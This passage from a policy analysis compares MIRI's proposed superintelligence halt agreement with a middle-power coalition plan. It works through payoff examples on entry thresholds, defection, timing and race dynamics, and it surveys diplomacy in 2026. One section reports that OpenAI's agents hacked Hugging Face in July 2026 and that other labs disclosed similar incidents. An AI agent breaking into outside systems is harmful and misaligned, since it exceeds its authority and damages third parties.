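In late 2025, Amadori and co-authors proposed another way to start a coalition. Their agreement assumes no help from either superpower. Middle powers would found it and use their joint economic weight to press all other states to accept limits on training, chips and research similar to MIRI's.

| | MIRI's halt agreement | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | Middle powers |
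| Ordinary restrictions on outsiders | No AI chips or chipmaking machines, perhaps no sales of AI services to members | Export controls on AI hardware and software, limits on sales of AI services to members |
| Penalties for dangerous work outside | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure and strikes | Tighter export controls, targeted sanctions, embargoes, full economic isolation |
| Last resort | Armed self-defence | Armed self-defence |
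| Hardest state to move | Another state close to the frontier | The two superpowers |

The treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. By signing before then, states could show one another that they were willing to act, without starting a confrontation they were too weak to win. A country such as Canada could sign early and would have no obligations if no one followed.

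After that, penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's actions. The treaty would define a series of forbidden steps in AI research and set a response to each, which all members would have to carry out together. A superpower would then know in advance what response each step would bring. It would also have to spread any retaliation over many countries, whereas a government that imposed sanctions alone would be the obvious target.

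The European Union currently has roughly 17 to 18 percent of world GDP but only about 6 percent of the world's population. India has nearly 18 percent of the population and about 4 percent of GDP. Together they would just pass both thresholds. But India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, and the European Union's members disagree on how hard to press Washington.

GDP and population are poor measures of how much a coalition could slow AI down. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of the critical steps in making advanced chips, but together they have well under a tenth of world GDP. A coalition could therefore include all four and still miss the GDP and population thresholds. One that met the thresholds without any of them would have little to withhold. The Montreal Protocol based its threshold on the product its members wanted to control.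 An AI treaty that did the same with computing power would have to include the United States, because most of the world's computing power is American.

There is also no evidence that 20 percent is above the tipping point. Amadori and co-authors think it is high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one. If the true tipping point is higher, the treaty could take effect and then stall, as the coalition of eight did. One remedy would be to phase duties in and delay the costliest penalties until the coalition had grown further.

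Amadori and co-authors expect the coalition to eventually turn the two superpowers against each other. If China joined, it would escape the penalties and strengthen those on the United States. Each superpower could therefore hurt the other by joining, and neither would want to be the last one outside. But the first to join would have to stop racing while its rival continued, so it would join only if it believed the enlarged coalition could stop the rival in time.

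### Picking off members one by one

A superpower could try to break up the coalition by pressing its members separately. The United States, for example, could offer Japan better terms on chips, threaten Canada with tariffs and remind Poland that it relies on American security guarantees. Each government would then have to weigh the coalition's penalties against what the United States could do to it individually.

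The superpower could very easily break a coalition just above the tipping point. In the 20-state example with costly penalties, each member of a 13-state coalition is only 0.15 better off inside than outside, so a threat or bribe worth slightly more than that would make one leave. The other 12 would then be indifferent, and the slightest pressure would make a second leave. After that, every remaining member would gain by leaving, so the coalition would collapse without further pressure. With all 20 states inside, each member would be 1.2 better off inside, so the superpower would need a threat or bribe eight times as large to make the first one leave.

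The entry threshold does not protect signatories from this kind of pressure before the treaty takes effect. They have no duties yet, but a superpower can punish them for signing. The draft State Department letter on Pax Silica, which would have barred its signatories from competing initiatives, shows how a superpower might do this without an open threat.

The first version of the middle-power proposal doesn't solve the problem. One remedy would be a heavy extra penalty for members that leave. If leavers lost a further 0.5 in the example, a superpower would have to offer a member more than 0.65 to leave, instead of more than 0.15. But the penalty could also discourage states from signing, since a government unsure of the others would be committing itself to a coalition that might fail.

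Leaders who believed in the danger would be a better protection. A government that joined for trade benefits might leave for better ones. A government that expected to lose its independence even in the best outcome of an American victory would be much harder to lure away, because its v_out in the participation condition is very low and no trade concession can raise it by much. Few governments have yet shown that they see their choice this way.

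### A state that expects to win everything

Penalties may not persuade a superpower to join. Suppose it expects a payoff of 0.8 from racing and 0.5 from joining. Penalties would have to reduce its payoff from racing by more than 0.3, which is as much as the small state loses if it is cut off from AI altogether. A superpower with its own models and data centres can't be cut off in that way, so lost trade would have to hurt it far more than it would hurt a small country. It might also accept even a deep recession as temporary if it expected permanent dominance in return. Amadori and co-authors accept that economic isolation could fail against a superpower that believes superintelligence is close.

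*The Coalition* makes the same concession. MIRI thinks that enough powerful actors may be set on winning the race that deterrence can't work, in which case states that want to survive would have to make the attempt impossible. It compares the possible cost to that of the Second World War, which took more than 40 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, but MIRI expects a halt to cost much less.

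Members could realistically make a holdout's attempt to build superintelligence impossible if it depends on their chips, but not if the holdout is the United States or a China with its own chip industry. Smuggling would weaken even a broad embargo. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Smugglers would have fewer places to buy from once all the main suppliers and both superpowers were members, which is another reason to expect the MIRI version to do better than the middle-power one.

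### Members who join under pressure

A state that signs only to avoid a penalty still has its old reasons to race for superintelligence. It may accept the agreement's chips and inspections in public and keep racing in secret.

The laggard that expects a mild loss would be 0.11 worse off keeping the agreement than staying out unpunished, so a penalty of 0.15 is enough to make it sign. But if it has an even chance of escaping detection, and would be penalized only if caught, its expected loss from cheating is only 0.075, so it would sign and then cheat. To make it comply, the penalty would have to exceed 0.22, or 0.44 if inspectors caught only a quarter of cheats. A coalition that grows by coercion therefore needs better inspectors than one whose members want the agreement to work.

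A reluctant member can also do more damage than an outsider, because members can buy chips. To limit this risk, MIRI would require the whole Council's consent before members sold chipmaking machines, even to one another, and would have inspectors watch how the chips were used. But small clusters are much harder to find than large data centres, so members would rely partly on whistleblowers, who are more likely to come forward in some countries than in others.

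Mutual benefits discourage cheating, because a member that values what it receives has something to lose if the others expel it. The case for coercion is therefore weakest when a laggard is offered nothing. A smaller penalty and a real share in the benefits would give it less reason to cheat.

### The risk of war

Both proposals allow force as a last resort, and using it could start the war they are meant to prevent. In MIRI's draft, a member that attacked a facility would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not seize territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* answers the worry about war by citing the agreement's peaceful alternatives, which include checks that don't depend on trust, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to leave.

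These limits would reassure members more than outsiders, who would have promised nothing. A nuclear-armed outsider could treat a strike on its data centre like any other attack. MIRI cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases stronger states attacked a state that had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which already had them, faced sanctions.

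The law is also uncertain. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Amadori and co-authors would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to such an attack, and they accept that their proposed measures depart from established custom. Other governments might treat those measures as a precedent for bombing any laboratory they feared.

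The danger of using force as a last resort is quite different in the two plans. If the United States and China led the coalition, the states using force would usually be much stronger than their target, and a threat might be enough. If middle powers led it, they would be threatening countries that could destroy them. That threat would be hard to believe, so it would add very little pressure despite adding a great deal of risk.

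A state weighing the risks of enforcing an agreement should also consider the risk of war without one. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence makes conflict between great powers more likely, and a state with good reason to expect a preventive war might accept some risk from enforcement. That risk depends partly on what the agreement would oblige the state to do. MIRI's draft would require members to assist reasonable measures against an outsider or at least not obstruct them, so a small state could stay out of the fighting.

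### Whether middle powers could lead

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer American or Chinese AI development at all. He credits the middle-power proposal with not understating how much pressure a prohibition would take. But he calls it an all-in strategy with no way to back out, which rewards any member that defects. He also thinks it would be impossible to persuade countries with different governments and interests to adopt it.

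He supports this by pointing to milder attempts. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and he expects American companies to call on their government whenever a rule becomes a real burden. He sees no way the United States would let other countries decide what it may do with AI. If European testing rules already meet this much resistance, an embargo would meet far more.

Leicht also thinks the strategy would have governments use scarce influence on the world's behalf when they need it for themselves. He wants middle powers to use it to protect their own economies and prepare for the misuse of AI, for example by investing in defences against cyberattacks. These measures would raise v_out whether or not an agreement came about. A better-prepared country would have less need to join one, but it could also resist a superpower's pressure for longer.

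The reply depends on what the national interest is. If a middle power would lose its independence to whichever superpower won, stopping the race serves its own interest as well as everybody else's. It would still be tempted to let others do the work, which an entry threshold with heavy penalties is meant to counter. The reply doesn't address Leicht's point about defection, and the 13-member example supports that point.

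The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* takes the opposite view to his. It argues that both superpowers have chosen self-interest over cooperation, so Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia must build the safety frameworks. This gives middle powers a reason to try, but no reason to expect success. Twenty states signed the Call for Control, but signing is weak evidence that they would bear the cost of an embargo.

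Leicht's objection has less force against a coalition that the superpowers lead, since middle powers would then be joining the stronger side. He also grants that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be economically suicidal, but governments might do it anyway if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough.

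## How the incentives change as superintelligence approaches

Governments that wait to use their influence until AI does serious damage may have less of it by then. While they wait, they learn more about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and bad news usually makes an agreement more attractive. But the frontrunner also builds up its own supply chain and needs partners less, so it has less reason to admit new members on good terms. It also becomes more likely that they can no longer join at all, because somebody has built superintelligence, the coalition has broken up or its members have stopped accepting new states.

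### Joining now or waiting to learn more

Suppose a state can join today or at one later date, when it will know whether the danger is high or low. For now it thinks the two are equally likely. If it joins, it gains a net 0.4 if the danger is high and loses a net 0.1 if the danger is low, in the same units as the participation condition. These figures roughly fit the supplier in the earlier examples, which would lose 5.5 in a catastrophe (a direct loss of 5 and a future worth 0.5). Suppose membership imposes a burden of 0.1 on the supplier and brings no extra benefits. If the danger is high and joining cuts the chance of losing control by nine percentage points, the supplier gains 0.09 × 5.5, or about 0.5, which leaves 0.4 after subtracting the burden. If the danger is low and joining doesn't reduce it, the supplier loses 0.1.

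Joining now is worth

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

A state that waits will join only if it learns that the danger is high. If k is the chance that the window closes first, waiting is worth

(1 − k) × 0.5 × 0.4 = (1 − k) × 0.2

Waiting is therefore better only if k is below 25 percent. If late joiners also get terms that are worse by 0.1, the state gains only 0.3 by joining late. Waiting is then worth at most 0.15, even if the window is certain to stay open, so it never beats joining now.

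The answer depends heavily on what the state believes at the start.

| Chance that the danger is high | Value of joining now | Waiting pays if the chance of closure is below | The same, if late terms are worse by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 58% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 25% | Never pays |
| 80% | 0.30 | 6% | Never pays |

A sceptical government has good reason to wait, while an alarmed one has almost none.

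Whether a state should wait also depends on how much it would lose by joining if the danger proved low. If it could then leave easily and lose only 0.02, it should wait only if the chance of closure was below 5 percent. MIRI's draft agreement gives a chipmaking state more reason to wait, because leaving would mean giving up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. If such a state would lose 0.3 by joining mistakenly, it should wait unless the chance of closure was above 75 percent. Easy exit attracts early members, but it also lets a member build up its strength and then leave to race.

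The example also assumes that the evidence will settle the question. If the evidence is right only four times in five, a state that follows it will sometimes join or stay out by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.15, the same as joining now, before allowing for the chance of closure. Experts who have seen the same incidents still disagree widely about the danger, so a government may never get much better evidence than that.

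### Why bad news may not bring a state in

Evidence of danger gives a state more reason to join only if its membership would reduce the danger. The small state in the earlier examples joins only for extra benefits of 0.1, which it enjoys only if humans keep control. If new evidence raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 50 percent, the expected value of those benefits would fall to 0.05. That is no more than what the state gives up by joining, so it would have no reason left to join. A government like Kenya's could therefore become more frightened and less interested in membership, unless its joining would remove the last place where banned research could continue.

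*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms deciding how far to advance a dangerous technology. If stopping removes the danger, a uniformly more dangerous technology always shortens the race. But if firms remain exposed after they stop, raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race.

A firm has less reason to avoid extra risk when the risk of catastrophe is already high, because it has less expected future income to lose. In a simplified example, a firm earns 1 a year now and would earn 1.1 after one more advance. It discounts future income by 5 percent a year, and a catastrophe would end its income for good, so its future is worth its yearly income divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 percent now and would be 2 percent after the advance, stopping is worth 1 / 0.06 = 16.7 and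 advancing is worth 1.1 / 0.07 = 15.7, so the firm stops. If the chances are instead 11 and 12 percent, stopping is worth 1 / 0.16 = 6.3 and advancing is worth 1.1 / 0.17 = 6.5, so the firm advances.

The same reasoning could apply to states, although they differ from firms. Evidence that the next step in AI development would be much more dangerous than the last favours a halt, but evidence that existing systems are already dangerous favours one only if the agreement also makes those systems safer.

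### Shrinking leverage and the terms of entry

Forethought warns that middle powers will lose leverage the longer they wait to demand protection from American superintelligence, because the United States will have pulled further ahead economically and militarily. It therefore wants them to press their demands constantly instead of saving them for one late negotiation.

Several plans for holding the frontrunner to its promises rely on partners hosting some of its machines, but allies may lose this source of leverage before they have acquired much of it. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, WGCU reported. He made the remark at a press conference and it is not yet a rule, but a government that was counting on this protection now has a reason to negotiate sooner.

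A supplier can also lose its leverage by using it, because a customer that is cut off has a reason to develop a replacement. Trump said at the same event that if America did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own. The United States would react the same way if Dutch or South Korean suppliers cut it off. A supplier's threat is therefore most useful before the supplier carries it out, and while a replacement would still take years.

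A laggard's leverage comes from its ability to resume racing. Suppose the frontrunner pays it every year to stay out. The payments are worth making while the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning. After several years without research, that chance might fall to 2 percent, and the frontrunner could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest a way round this in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.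 A laggard that keeps falling behind therefore has a deadline for making such a bargain, and may not recognise it until it has passed.

Early members can also influence the rules. The Tribune advises India to use its leverage now to help define "AI incident" and "capability threshold", before the United States and China settle the definitions between themselves. It describes India's options as narrowing, because India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and has stayed out of China's rival AI organisation. In MacAskill's plan for a joint project, founders receive protections that later members do not.

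However, some states can join on easier terms if they wait. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects major economies to join first and do much of the monitoring while it is most expensive, which would make it easier for smaller countries to join later. If late terms were better by 0.05 in the two-date example, waiting would be the better choice as long as the chance of closure was below 33 percent.

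How the incentives change also depends on the kind of agreement. A joint project that has learned to make its own chips has little use for another supplier, so a supplier outside the project should expect its terms to worsen. A halt agreement may need new members more as time passes, because better algorithms would let more countries host dangerous research. A country that could host such research might therefore be offered better terms later, provided that the halt lasts that long.

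### When a state thinks it is close

Penalties lose much of their force as superintelligence gets nearer. Sanctions do their damage year by year, so the total depends on how long the target expects them to last. Suppose an embargo lowers a superpower's payoff by 0.05 a year and would end if the superpower won the race. The expected loss is 0.5 if superintelligence is ten years away, but only 0.1 if it is two years away. A superpower that expected 0.8 from racing before the embargo and 0.5 from joining the agreement would join in the first case but not in the second.

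The proposal for a coalition of middle powers depends on the coalition forming early, when trade and diplomatic pressure may be enough to persuade a superpower to join the agreement. An embargo that might have worked then could fail once the superpower thinks it is close to building superintelligence first, however large and determined the coalition is.

A member of the agreement might also try to build superintelligence first. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a state will "dash for the finish line" if it believes it can get there before anyone can stop it. The other members would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had their own computing hardware and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

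A state is more tempted to break the agreement and race to superintelligence if it could finish before the others responded. If a secret project needs two years and the coalition can find and stop it in six months, it would probably fail. If better algorithms cut the work to four months, it would probably succeed. To address this problem, the MIRI team would let the agreement's technical body tighten the limits on training and chip clusters immediately, for 30 days unless the governing council objected. This would help only if the body noticed the algorithmic progress in time.

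A state that waited would therefore join when the agreement was most fragile. The value of membership, v_in, could be falling just as the evidence for joining was strongest.

### What rivals know about one another

As the technology matures, governments will also learn more about one another's progress, and this changes how much risk they take. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. Two states draw their capabilities at random and choose how much safety to give up for speed, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State i's chance of beating state j is

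e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

Here a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and the decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly performance determines who wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time when m is 2, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed then buys a large gain in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that states will be careful early on, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and less careful once success looks near. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work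 would take, and it greatly increased funding. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. (His colleagues had by then shown that this was improbable.)

Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a state safer or more reckless. Two states can both relax if they discover that they are far apart, but each has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if they discover that they are close. In one numerical example with high enmity between the states, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when m is below 6, and secrecy is safer when m is above 6.

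Emery-Xu and colleagues fit four historical cases to this pattern.

| Gap between rivals | Progress was secret | Progress was public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the space race |
| Large | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles | Low risk: countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Openness might have prevented that build-up. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, pushed the United States to speed up its own space programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them and each has other explanations. South Africa, for example, had reasons for secrecy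 unrelated to keeping a rival calm.

The effect of a widening gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which describes a related model, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk if hostility is high. A frontrunner that pulls away from a bitter enemy may therefore make that enemy more reckless.

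These results suggest that exchanging information under an AI agreement helps most while the technology is still uncertain. When superintelligence is near, inspectors could reduce the danger by confirming that each state is within the limits without publishing its capabilities. A state that joins early can help establish such inspections before a close race becomes highly dangerous.

### After the breach of Hugging Face

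The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tests whether visible danger changes what governments do. The baseline is the Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries signed in February. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reported that organisers extended the summit by a day because countries disagreed over the text. Twelve reluctant countries, including the United States, then joined because a clause made the guidelines voluntary and non-binding.

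After the July breach, 20 governments and the European Commission signed the Call for Control, which asked for more than Delhi had offered, including mandatory testing and a possible international institution. The signatories cited cases such as the breach, according to The Tribune. The reason Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave was that the risks cross borders and safeguards need international cooperation, The Straits Times reported. The Call did not explicitly propose slowing AI development.

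| Government | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed the Call for Control | Signed the Paris declaration |
| Britain, France, Japan | Did not sign the Call | Signed the Paris declaration |
| India, South Korea | Did not sign the Call | Signed only the American-led supply agreement |
| United States, China | Did not sign the Call, but agreed to hold regular talks | Reached an unwritten understanding on military AI and promised joint guardrails |

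Britain, France and Japan took only limited steps towards an agreement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments at the signing and notes that the list was still growing. Britain and Japan are not among the six, but they appear on the longer Dutch list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that both countries' prime ministers took part in the meeting, where Japan's stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement.

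Trump's stated position also changed. Before his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and he called the wider alarm a hoax. In November he said the technology might be "too super" and announced the guardrails. WGCU called this a new move for him and noted that he was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may have influenced him more than the attack on Hugging Face.

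US-China talks have produced little so far. Before the November summit, Bessent said the two governments would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Afterwards, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the understanding on human control of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

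Ten more principles, this time for companies, followed in early December. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III convened in Scotland. No government had accepted a binding limit on developing superintelligence.

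This is some evidence that visible danger prompts states to act, though only by holding talks, testing AI and sharing reports. It is hard to say how much of this the July breach caused, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, a former Anthropic researcher warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown. The breach also gave governments more reason to fear AI, but it did not make any one country's signing an agreement more effective at reducing the danger.

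Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, judged that governments had largely ignored the companies' appeals for treaties, and saw very little hope for the moment that the United States and China would accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. For the near term, he favoured a standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The task force began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. It lists countries with weak rules rather than sending inspectors to banks, and banks then often stop doing business in those countries.

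The task force's history suggests a reason to join even a weak agreement early. It was able to adopt rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it already existed. An AI body could tighten its standards just as quickly after a serious incident, whereas governments starting from nothing would first have to negotiate who belonged and who voted. The comparison is imperfect, since banks obey the task force partly to keep their access to the dollar, and the United States backed it from the beginning. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join an AI equivalent, especially if their trading partners did, but their conduct since July only modestly supports that prediction.

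### A leader with less reason to sign

The frontrunner might even become less cooperative as the danger grows. A state close to building superintelligence has less to fear from losing the race and more to give up by stopping. Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two rivals shows how the danger compares with the incentive to keep racing. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as life under the agreement, the leader joins only when the chance of catastrophe from racing is above the following levels.

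| Leader's chance of winning | Danger needed before it joins |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 33% |

Suppose a leader sees a 70 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. It would join the agreement. If a few years later it sees a 90 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, it would refuse, even though its estimate of the danger has doubled. Better evidence persuades such a leader to join only if its estimate of the danger rises fast enough to offset its growing confidence that it will win.

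American officials have spoken as though winning the race to superintelligence were worth a great deal. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after returning from China, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Such statements are partly bargaining, and they reflect what a government wants others to believe as much as what it would do once the danger was clear.

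Pressure inside the United States could have the opposite effect. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban. The engineers closest to the technology would probably see the danger first, and they work in the leading state. If they persuaded their government, it could become more willing to stop as its chances of building superintelligence first improved.

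Even a confident frontrunner might welcome a pause that preserved its lead. A state that waits until the frontrunner has almost built superintelligence may therefore still be able to join an agreement, but the terms would probably preserve that lead.
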